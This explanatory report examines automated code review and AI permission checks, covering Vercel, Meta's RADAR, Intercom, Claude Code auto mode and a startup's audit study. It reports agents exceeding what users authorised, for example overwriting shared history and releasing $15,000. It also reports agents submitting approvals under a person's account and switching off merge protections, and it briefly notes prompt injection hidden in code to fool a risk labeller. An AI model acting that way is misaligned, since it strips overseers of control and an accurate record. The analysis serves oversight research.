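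Review has other purposes that bug counts don't measure. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, training newcomers, team awareness and governance. A colleague who has read the code can repair it while its author is on holiday. Review also provides separation of duties, since a dishonest programmer can't add a change that sends customers' data elsewhere unless the reviewer misses it or helps her.

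A reviewer may also notice that nobody needs the change. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes reviewing for Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine. He still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom rather than the cause. Tests do little to catch these problems because they check whether the code does what its author intended.

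### Why software is easier to hand over

Zhao says agents changed programming first because its materials are kept together and its tests are quick. Both reasons also apply to code review. An agent can read the code, its tests and the record of who changed each file without asking for access to another department's system.

Most changes are also easy to undo. Engineers can revert a change by merging a second one that cancels it, or roll back the live service to its previous version. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that a merged change reaches customers in 12 minutes on average. If a correction reaches them as quickly, a misaligned button might be visible for half an hour, which makes L in the cost rule very small.

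But some changes are much harder to undo, and length is a poor guide to which ones. In an example from Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now*, a twelve-line database change that adds an index to a table with fifty million rows can lock the table and take the whole service down, while 3,000 lines of code regenerated from an updated specification may carry almost no risk. Reverting code doesn't restore deleted records or make a leaked password secret again. A company that wants to drop human review therefore has to sort its changes by what they could damage.

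### Vercel's three phases

The web hosting company Vercel keeps its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards in one repository that receives over 400 pull requests a week. Until recently, a person had to approve each one. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that these pull requests took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. Yet reviewers had approved more than half without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

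The company set up an AI model to label each pull request as high or low risk. High-risk changes include those to logins, payments, security and data integrity. Low-risk ones include styling, documentation, tests and features that are still switched off. The model must quote the relevant lines and explain its reasoning before labeling the change. Two fixed rules override the model's label. A change to 100 or more files is always high-risk, and changes to certain protected files always need a human reviewer.

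In the first phase, staff compared the agent's risk labels with their own assessments and spent about three weeks revising the model's instructions until the labels were accurate enough. The labels had no effect on anyone's work during this phase. In the second phase, the agent posted its label and reasons on every pull request, with a link for engineers to report mistakes. In the third, it began approving low-risk changes by itself. Authors could still ask a colleague for a review, and high-risk changes still required one.

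Vercel had decided in advance to stop the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, three times its usual level, if rollbacks tripled, or if its engineers turned against the experiment. The limit on reverts was loose, because low-risk changes that people still reviewed had a revert rate of only 0.39%. The rate for changes that skipped review could have been more than ten times as high without reaching 5.1%. But Vercel also judged the results against a stricter limit of 1%.

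The agent now merges 58% of the repository's pull requests without a human reviewer, and the mean time to merge has fallen to 10.9 hours. Large high-risk changes now wait 9.0 hours for a first review, down from 24.7, presumably because reviewers have fewer other changes to read.

The model marked 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high-risk. The other 7% to 8% were mislabelled and could have merged unread unless a fixed rule stopped them. Someone could also try to fool the model by hiding instructions to it in the code. Vercel removes invisible characters and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. An attacker would want the model to label a dangerous change as low-risk, which is worse than the worst case Vercel describes, in which one low-risk change gets automatic approval. The rule about protected files is a better defence, because it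 works even if the model is completely fooled.

### How Vercel compared reverts

During the experiment, 671 low-risk changes skipped review and engineers reverted none of them. They reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that a colleague had reviewed. (That means 57% of low-risk changes skipped review, so the 58% of all pull requests must either come from a later period or count only low-risk ones.)

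This comparison is fairer than most because the same model had labelled both groups low-risk. But engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and they probably chose the ones they were least sure about. There were also only two reverts, both in the reviewed group, which would happen about 19% of the time even if review made no difference. The experiment makes a large rise in reverts from skipping review unlikely, but it can't show whether reviewers of low-risk changes catch anything.

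Vercel also reports that reviewers asked for corrections on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests, a more useful figure for deciding whether those reviews are worth the time. Suppose that 0.9% of reviews led to a correction, that each correction fixed a real fault, and that a review takes ten minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Each fault caught then costs about $1,850, without counting the delay. That is far too much for a wrong shade of grey on a documentation page, but cheap for a fault that stops new customers from signing up.

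Only one rollback in the experiment involved an incident, and it came from a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model had correctly labelled the change high-risk, but a human reviewer approved it.

### RADAR's sequence of filters at Meta

Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), works on a much larger scale. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share that reviewers got to within 24 hours shrank.

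Meta first applies fixed rules to a change written by an AI tool. Meta must have approved the tool based on its record, and the change must not touch open-source code or code covered by the US law on financial reporting. A language model that Meta (2025) built to predict whether a change will cause an incident in the live service then gives the change a risk score. In some parts of the company, changes from tools with a good safety record qualify to skip human review if they are in the safest 50%, while changes from other tools must be in the safest 20%. Finally, another language model checks the change for business logic that needs human judgment, and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher.

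A change that fails any filter goes to a person. A change that passes every filter waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it, and then merges. Meta also limits how many changes some tools can make in a day. Scripts that make the same mechanical edit in many places skip most of these steps because people approve the script instead of each edit.

The default is stricter for code that people write, and only the safest 5% of changes qualify to be merged before review. The author must also have a suitable job and be on a team's emergency rota, presumably so that someone is available if the change breaks something. If the change passes, the author can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. That later review is also dropped if the change passes a second, stricter set of checks.

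RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the incident rate. Both comparisons include changes that RADAR reviewed but did not merge itself, so they don't measure how often code fails when no human has checked it. The paper also reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". A fall of more than 100% is impossible, so the figure may mean that other changes took several times as long.

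### Why low-risk changes make any reviewer look good

RADAR approves changes that look unlikely to fail, so those changes should fail less often than others no matter who approves them. The risk score specifically predicts incidents, which may be why the gap is much wider for incidents than for reverts.

The effect can be strong enough to make a worse reviewer look safer. Suppose a company has an automated reviewer check 10,000 low-risk changes and people check 10,000 high-risk ones. The automated reviewer lets through faults in 0.4% of its changes, and the human reviewers in 3% of theirs. The company will count 40 faults from the automated reviewer and 300 from the human reviewers, so the automated one appears to be 7.5 times as safe. But people would have let through faults in only 0.2% of the low-risk changes, which is 20 faults, half as many as the automated reviewer.

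Meta's researchers acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. Their more relevant evidence comes from experts who examined every incident and apparently concluded (the footnote is unclear) that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. The experts made this judgment in hindsight, but it concerns the changes that RADAR handled.

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, approves over 19% of its pull requests automatically. It reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. For frontend code, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. These figures compare changes by who wrote them, not by whether a person approved them, although Intercom presents them as evidence for its automated approval.

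Agents produce over 93% of Intercom's pull requests. Even if every automatically approved change came from an agent, people must have approved about four-fifths of the agents' work. The low revert rates may therefore be due in good part to human reviewers. The rates may also be low because engineers keep some tasks for themselves, and those are probably harder.

Intercom piloted automated approval on just over 100 pull requests, and none were reverted. But even if 2% of such changes were bad enough to revert, a pilot of 100 would have no reverts about 13% of the time. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 AI-written changes went live without human approval, and Intercom gives no separate revert rate for them.

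Other firms have published less about quality. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes the approach at Ona, which sells coding agents. The AI can approve a change only if it meets conditions such as being under 1,000 lines and not affecting databases, infrastructure, logins or audit logs. A person still has to click the merge button, but this adds little independent checking because engineers often merge their own approved changes. The number of merged changes tripled in four weeks, though Ona also changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time. Stark gives no revert rates.

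Merging software changes without a human reviewer is becoming more common. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the project's maintainers, using a system modelled on RADAR. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a test version of a set of reviewing agents in November 2026.

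### A comparison that would settle it

A company could test whether its automated reviewer is as good as a person by randomly sending half of the changes that pass its filters to human reviewers, then comparing the number of reverts and incidents in each half. Vercel, Meta and Intercom do not report having done this.

Like the MASAI screening trial, this trial would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, a company would need about 5,800 changes in each group. Vercel would need more than six months to collect that many, even if every pull request in the repository were low-risk. Meta could easily collect enough, since RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day.

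A count of reverts would have to run for some months, since a fault can go unnoticed until unusual conditions expose it. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a faulty fix to Microsoft's servers that stayed in use for over three months before an outage in November 2026. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, but a four-week count would have missed a fault like this whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

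It might also be better to randomly assign whole teams instead of single changes. A programmer who knows that no colleague will read her code may take less care over it, much as village officials in Olken's Indonesian study stole more when an audit was unlikely. A trial that assigns single changes won't measure this effect if she doesn't know in advance which ones a human will review.

### Agent-written changes in public repositories

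Public code on GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, shows how people treat agents' work when no company policy governs it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for fairly popular projects. It found no recorded review for 61% and no visible human involvement for 84%.

Whether an agent or a human wrote the code may have little effect on how often people visibly take part in a pull request. In projects that received both kinds, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Agents may simply have contributed most to projects where people rarely leave comments. A maintainer can also read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything, but this still fails for auditing because an outsider can't distinguish a silent review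 from no review.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the baseline of about 14% for human-written changes in early 2026, which would mean people became more careful with agents over time. But the result depends on what counts as a review. For about 40% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if she counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. For separation of duties, she counts as the author because she prepared the change.

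Zhong and colleagues found that developers in these projects adopted 16.6% of the edits that AI reviewers proposed, compared with 56.5% of those from people. The AI reviewers proposed more than three times as many, so each group contributed about 14,500 edits that developers kept. However, developers also had to deal with about 73,000 AI proposals that they didn't use.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers merged 45% of pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers, compared with 68% of those with comments only from people. The paper recommends keeping human reviewers. The gap is weak evidence for this, because a change that no maintainer comments on may be one that nobody wanted. Part of a reviewer's job is also to stop bad changes, so a high merge rate is not a sign of good reviewing.

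Both studies judge AI reviewers by their comments, while RADAR and Vercel's agent mainly have to recognise harmless changes. A model could do that well and still write too many useless comments. The studies also cover many changes that those companies would have sent to a person.

Open-source projects also have to deal with agent-written pull requests from strangers, a problem that companies mostly avoid. DataFusion's backlog grew from about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb used to treat the work put into a pull request as evidence that its author cared about the project, and reviewed each one carefully in return. With an agent, a stranger can now produce one faster than he can read it. Vercel's engineers usually make changes that their colleagues have already agreed on, so a reviewer has less reason to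 ask whether the change should exist.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

If automated approval were failing badly, some companies would probably have brought back human reviewers. Amazon is the best-known possible example. Its shopping site had several serious outages in March 2026. One lasted six hours and stopped customers from checking out, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*.

The Financial Times obtained an internal Amazon briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with AI assistance, among other causes. According to The Decoder's account of the story, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. But Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that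 AI-written code had caused none of them.

Amazon had an obvious interest in playing down the role of AI. But even if the newspaper's account were entirely accurate, it would be weak evidence against automated approval, because the reports describe engineers using AI to help make changes. None suggests that an AI reviewer approved the changes in place of a person.

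## Permission prompts in coding agents

Code review happens after a coding agent has finished, and some of the agent's actions never appear in the code. While fixing a bug, it may delete a folder, install a package or change a live database, and rejecting the pull request doesn't undo any of that. Coding agents therefore have an earlier checkpoint, where they show the user such a command and run it only if she approves.

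Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required users by default to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users who found this tiresome could turn the prompts off. In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of a third option, auto mode, in which a separate AI model makes most of these decisions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

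Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without any check, because these actions are harmless or easy to reverse. Most other actions go to the checking model, which first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the model reasons about the action at more length. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick step alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and the two steps together had a rate of 0.4%. A false alarm usually does little harm, since the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user.

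### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with ordinary users, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 of them (89.0%).

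Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode stopped it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, 943 would have been stopped, raising the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the model's. Presumably the commands that the model missed also looked less alarming to people.

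Under the cost rule, the human check is worth much less when auto mode is already running. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, answering a prompt takes five seconds, and a programmer's time costs $100 an hour. With no other check in place, people as attentive as these testers would catch one dangerous command for about every 7,400 prompts, which would cost about $1,000. With auto mode running, they would need about 175,500 prompts for each extra catch, which would cost about $24,400. Paying that much makes sense only where one command could do very expensive damage, such as deleting a company's customer database. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that run a live service).

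The testers may have been less careful than most users because they were not working on their own projects and lost nothing if a command wrecked the one they were using. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too low for a developer with a month of her own work on the machine.

The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but differences between testers could account for part of the drop. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment at random. People who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may include more of them.

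The 89% may be too high for real work, because clearly dangerous commands should be the easiest to recognise. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted, auto mode missed nine (17%). In those nine, it usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" does not clearly authorise overwriting the shared history of the code. The agent that mistook a program director's report for a donor's permission to release $15,000 made a similar error. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch some of these. Anthropic calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for users who check every action carefully.

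In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the automated check is better than constant prompts but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### What users do with the prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone can't show whether users check what they approve, just as the rate at which insurers' doctors agree with the software can't show whether the doctors check its output. A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see whether users reject it.

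Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. So for many users, auto mode replaced very little human review.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and concludes that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user cannot tell what the script will do without opening it.

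Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

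Users chose which mode to work in, so this comparison has the same weakness as Meta's and Intercom's figures on automated code review. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice would have kept manual approval for the riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the gap could appear without any difference in safety. The controlled experiment is better evidence that auto mode catches more.

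### Why people stop reading

A common explanation for careless approval is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they have already had to approve so much. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer said that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 practitioners surveyed, who could choose more than one answer, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

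But people may also stop reading for perfectly rational reasons. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. The AI gets the task right with probability a. If the worker puts effort s into checking, she notices an error with probability φ(s), at a cost to her of c(s). She then redoes the task at cost C and gets it right with probability w. If success instead of failure is worth V to her, she chooses the effort that maximises

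(1 − a)·(w·V − C)·φ(s) − c(s)

The first part is the expected benefit of catching errors, and the second is the effort of looking for them. Her employer's calculation would be similar, but V would be larger because the employer bears most of the loss from a failure, and her effort would count for less because the employer bears only part of it. The employer would therefore usually want her to check more than she chooses to.

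The same logic applies to a permission prompt. Suppose again that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that reading the prompt properly takes 15 seconds, or 42 cents' worth of time, and catches 60% of dangerous commands. If a bad command costs the company $5,000, reading each prompt saves it an average of $3. If the same command causes the programmer $100 worth of trouble, reading each prompt saves her an average of only 6 cents. It would make sense for her to click "approve" without reading, although her employer would want her to read the prompt.

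Huang and colleagues also find that small changes can abruptly change how a worker uses AI. In their main numerical example, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and success is worth 14 points more to the worker than failure. Some workers are too poor at spotting the AI's errors to benefit from checking its work. If such a worker spends 1.3 points of effort doing the task, doing it herself is worth 0.75 × 14 − 1.3 = 9.2 points to her and handing it over is worth 0.65 × 14 = 9.1, so she does it herself. If the AI improves to 66%, handing the task over is worth 9.24 points, so she hands over every task without checking. The AI's improvement therefore lowers the success rate on her tasks from 75% to 66%.

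The jump is this sharp partly because the model treats delegation as all or nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises as the worker delegates more, the change is smoother, but some workers still delegate too much. They also use one clinician's diagnoses of 38 cases to show how to fit the model to data. The clinician matched the experts on 17 cases working alone and 15 with AI, but took 173 seconds per case alone and 117 with AI. This is far too little data to test the model, but it illustrates the kind of trade-off the model describes.

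If the model is right, telling people about the risks won't do much unless it changes the consequences they face for a mistake. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which they did because heavy users probably hear of more problems and also approve more.

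Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This may be because programmers have to answer to colleagues for the code they submit, but nobody sees which prompts they read.

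Paying people for accuracy had no clear effect in an experiment with 2,784 participants. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked them to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI system. The bonus, 75 pence for the most accurate tenth, may have been too small, or participants may already have been doing their best. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Similarly, a bonus can't help a user who doesn't know what a command does.

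Beck and colleagues also made half of the participants type in a correction whenever they rejected a figure. These participants accepted more wrong figures, as the model predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, which suggests that employers should consider who does the checking as well as how much to pay them.

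### Cheaper checks

Another remedy is to make checking easier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the prompt doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

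The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
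| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Giving people more information helped considerably, though they took longer and rejected slightly more safe requests. Organising the information may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the effect of organising it could be anywhere from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more.

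Even with the most basic prompt, these volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But the tasks differed, and the volunteers had nothing else to do. Half the requests they saw were also unsafe. Few programmers would spend 33 seconds on each of 100 prompts a day when almost all are harmless. The more detailed prompt seems better suited to the few actions an automated check has already flagged.

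The kind of extra information also matters. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles, about 30% of which were wrong. Participants took an average of 45.8 seconds per correct judgement with the whole article, 33.0 seconds with the three most relevant paragraphs, and 25.4 seconds with an AI-written explanation.

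Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the kinds of mistake did. Judging from the averages, people accepted roughly 26% of the wrong answers when they had the article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. The explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, which raises accuracy when most answers are right but defeats the purpose of a check. When an answer summarised several parts of an article, people did best with the whole article. A permission prompt should therefore probably show the evidence, such as the files a command will delete, and leave out the agent's argument for deleting them. In Anthropic's auto mode, the checking model likewise receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations.

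Showing developers the changes an agent makes may also help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which record those changes line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests for sensitive files. However, those developers may simply be more careful people.

### Fewer prompts and whole plans

If people stop reading permission prompts because there are too many, removing prompts for harmless actions should restore their attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that prompts fell by 84% when Claude Code ran commands in a sandbox, a closed-off area where they can do little damage. There is less evidence that people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

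In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software each supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. Participants who had to approve or deny every action allowed 40% of those seven. For a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for participants to review, including all seven that went too far. This group allowed 46% of the seven.

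Some participants may have welcomed the extra help. For instance, most approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the shares are 32% and 40%, so the group with fewer prompts still did no better. A session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to matter much, and fewer prompts might help more over a full working day. Still, escalating the right cases to a person is not enough to make her stop them.

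A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could have blocked a whole category, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked for permission, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far.

Users are more willing to reject a plan than a single action. Claude Code can describe its intended steps before starting, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan appears once, at a natural pause, and describes the work in terms of the user's goals. A prompt for a single action typically shows one line of code and appears in the middle of other work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* finds that these prompts give users less information than any other kind of prompt.

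The 39% doesn't show that people catch more dangers in plans. A user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind or prefers a simpler design, and nobody seems to have planted dangerous steps in plans to see whether users notice. But reviewing plans does suit the problems developers most often step in to fix. Wu and colleagues found that 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated. Only 34% intervened because of a risky command.

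A plan can't replace the check on each action, because the agent may depart from it or run into something nobody expected. In the auditor example, "send the summary totals" would have been a good plan, but the violation came when the agent put the wrong data in the file. It seems sensible for the user to approve the plan and for an automated check to compare each action with it. A detailed plan might also help with the cases auto mode gets wrong, because approving "delete these three branches on my own machine" shows what the user agreed to more clearly than typing "clean up".

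## An approval record that could not show who decided

When a programmer clicks "approve" without reading, the record still correctly shows who clicked. If an agent can act through her account, the record can be wrong about that too. In *Who Approved This?*, Bashi (2026) describes this problem at his own company, Bashi AI, where he is the technical lead of a three-person engineering team. The London startup's software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for investment funds.

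### What the company wanted to show an auditor

Prospective clients asked how the startup protected their documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. According to arc42's *SOC 2*, an independent accounting firm conducts the audit by examining a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. The firm then issues a report, rather than a certificate, that the company can share with customers.

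One of the audit's criteria, CC8.1, covers changes to software, infrastructure, data and procedures. It requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve these changes, among other steps (Kirkpatrick, 2019, *SOC 2 Academy*). It does not require a second person to read each change, and the company has to choose its own evidence that it controls changes.

Bashi AI chose a rule that GitHub could enforce and record. Every change to the main branch (the shared version of the code) and every release to customers had to pass the automated tests and get approval from an account other than the author's. This separation of duties was easy to audit, because an auditor could look up which account had approved any change and whether the tests had passed first.

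The approval record is good evidence of who decided only if each account stands for one person. By September 2026, Bashi was running many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through his own GitHub account. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals in his name, and another merged the pull requests. The two engineers also used agents through their own accounts, and no agent had a separate account.

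### The 71 approvals

Bashi studied all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and linked 657 of them to agents. He searched about 2,240 transcripts of agent sessions on his computer for commands that submitted an approval or a merge, and matched those commands to GitHub's records. He checked 30 of these matches by hand, and 29 were right.

The team began working under the rule on 28 September, with some exceptions, and enforced it continuously from 3 October. In those last two weeks, 263 changes reached the main branch, not counting automatic updates by a bot. All 263 had a valid approval and had passed the tests:

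| Account that approved the change | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Bashi's, through an agent | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| Bashi's only, through an agent | An engineer's, marked as agent work | 57 |
| Bashi's only, through an agent | An engineer's, unmarked | 14 |

So 71 changes, or 27%, had no approval other than one an agent had submitted through Bashi's account. An agent had also worked on 57 of these changes, yet GitHub showed one person approving another's work.

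Bashi's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests from 28 September onwards, and an agent submitted every approval. Bashi had made some of the decisions himself and told the agent to pass them on. He had left others to agents with instructions to review the code critically. He kept no record of which decisions were his and can't reconstruct one now, so nobody can tell which of the 71 changes a person considered, though it may have been many of them.

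Bashi could not be sure the engineers' approvals were human work either, because he had no transcripts from their computers. One engineer told him that agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer then checks their findings and decides whether to approve. A human makes that decision, but on GitHub it looks the same as an approval an agent gave by itself.

### Evidence for each step

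Bashi lists what evidence exists for each step of a change that went through his account:

| Step | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the change | Agent markers, and the command that opened the pull request | How much an agent wrote |
| Reviewing the code | Transcript of the agent's review, and the engineers' survey answers | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | None | Whether Bashi or an agent decided |
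| Submitting the approval | GitHub shows the account, and the transcript shows the agent session | Nothing |
| Merging | GitHub shows the account, and the transcript shows the session or script | Who gave the instruction |

The evidence is most complete for submitting the approval, which is only a command. There is no evidence for the decision, even though separation of duties is about who decides.

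Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days. Unless the company saves copies, an auditor who arrives six months later will find only GitHub's records, in which every approval looks like Bashi's own. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product, where he expects the auditor to choose changes to test.

Even when the record names the right person, it can misstate the decision. Around the end of the study, an engineer approved two agent-written pull requests on condition that someone first fix a related fault. The condition was in the review text, but GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals. Both changes were merged through Bashi's account without the fix.

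### Recomputing the rule

Bashi's agents could change GitHub's protection settings as well as submit approvals, so he could not assume that the rule had always been on. He therefore wrote a procedure that works out from the underlying records whether each merge complied. It looks for two things:

- an approval from another account, given before the merge, that names the exact final version of the code and that nobody withdrew or replaced with a later review
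- a test run on the same version that finished successfully before the merge, and that was the latest run to have started by then

The exact version matters because code often changes after someone approves it. From 28 September onwards, GitHub cancelled approvals on a quarter of pull requests for this reason.

The procedure confirmed that all 263 merges had followed the rule. It also found lapses, mostly from before 3 October or on branches that the rule didn't cover. Agents had switched off enforcement around some merges, and a script had misread test results. An auditor who checked only the settings in mid-October would have seen that the rule was on but missed this history.

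The study's obvious weakness is that its author is also its main subject. Bashi directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and manages the two engineers he surveyed. Claude helped him analyse the data and write the paper, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. But he had little reason to invent a finding that embarrasses his company shortly before an audit, so omissions are a bigger worry than exaggeration. He suggests that an engineer rerun the procedure, which would test the compliance figures, but no one can test his statement that he made some of the decisions himself.

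### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor needs to ask separately whether the rule ran, whether the judgement was sound, and who is accountable for it. GitHub's records show that the rule ran, with an approval and a passing test for each of the 263 merges. But a rule can run correctly and still give bad results, as Robodebt's did.

Whether the judgement was sound depends on what the reviewer examined. Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values. One engineer found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own computer, although it had passed in the official run. The study doesn't report how many of the 71 changes turned out to be faulty, so the agents' approvals may have been as good as a person's, or much worse.

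Bashi let agents use his account, so it seems fair to hold him responsible for what they did with it. But if one of these changes exposed a client's documents, the company would need to know whether he had misjudged the code or had given an agent too much authority. If he misjudged the code, he should review more carefully, but if he gave an agent too much authority, the company should change what agents may approve.

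### When both the preparer and the approver are agents

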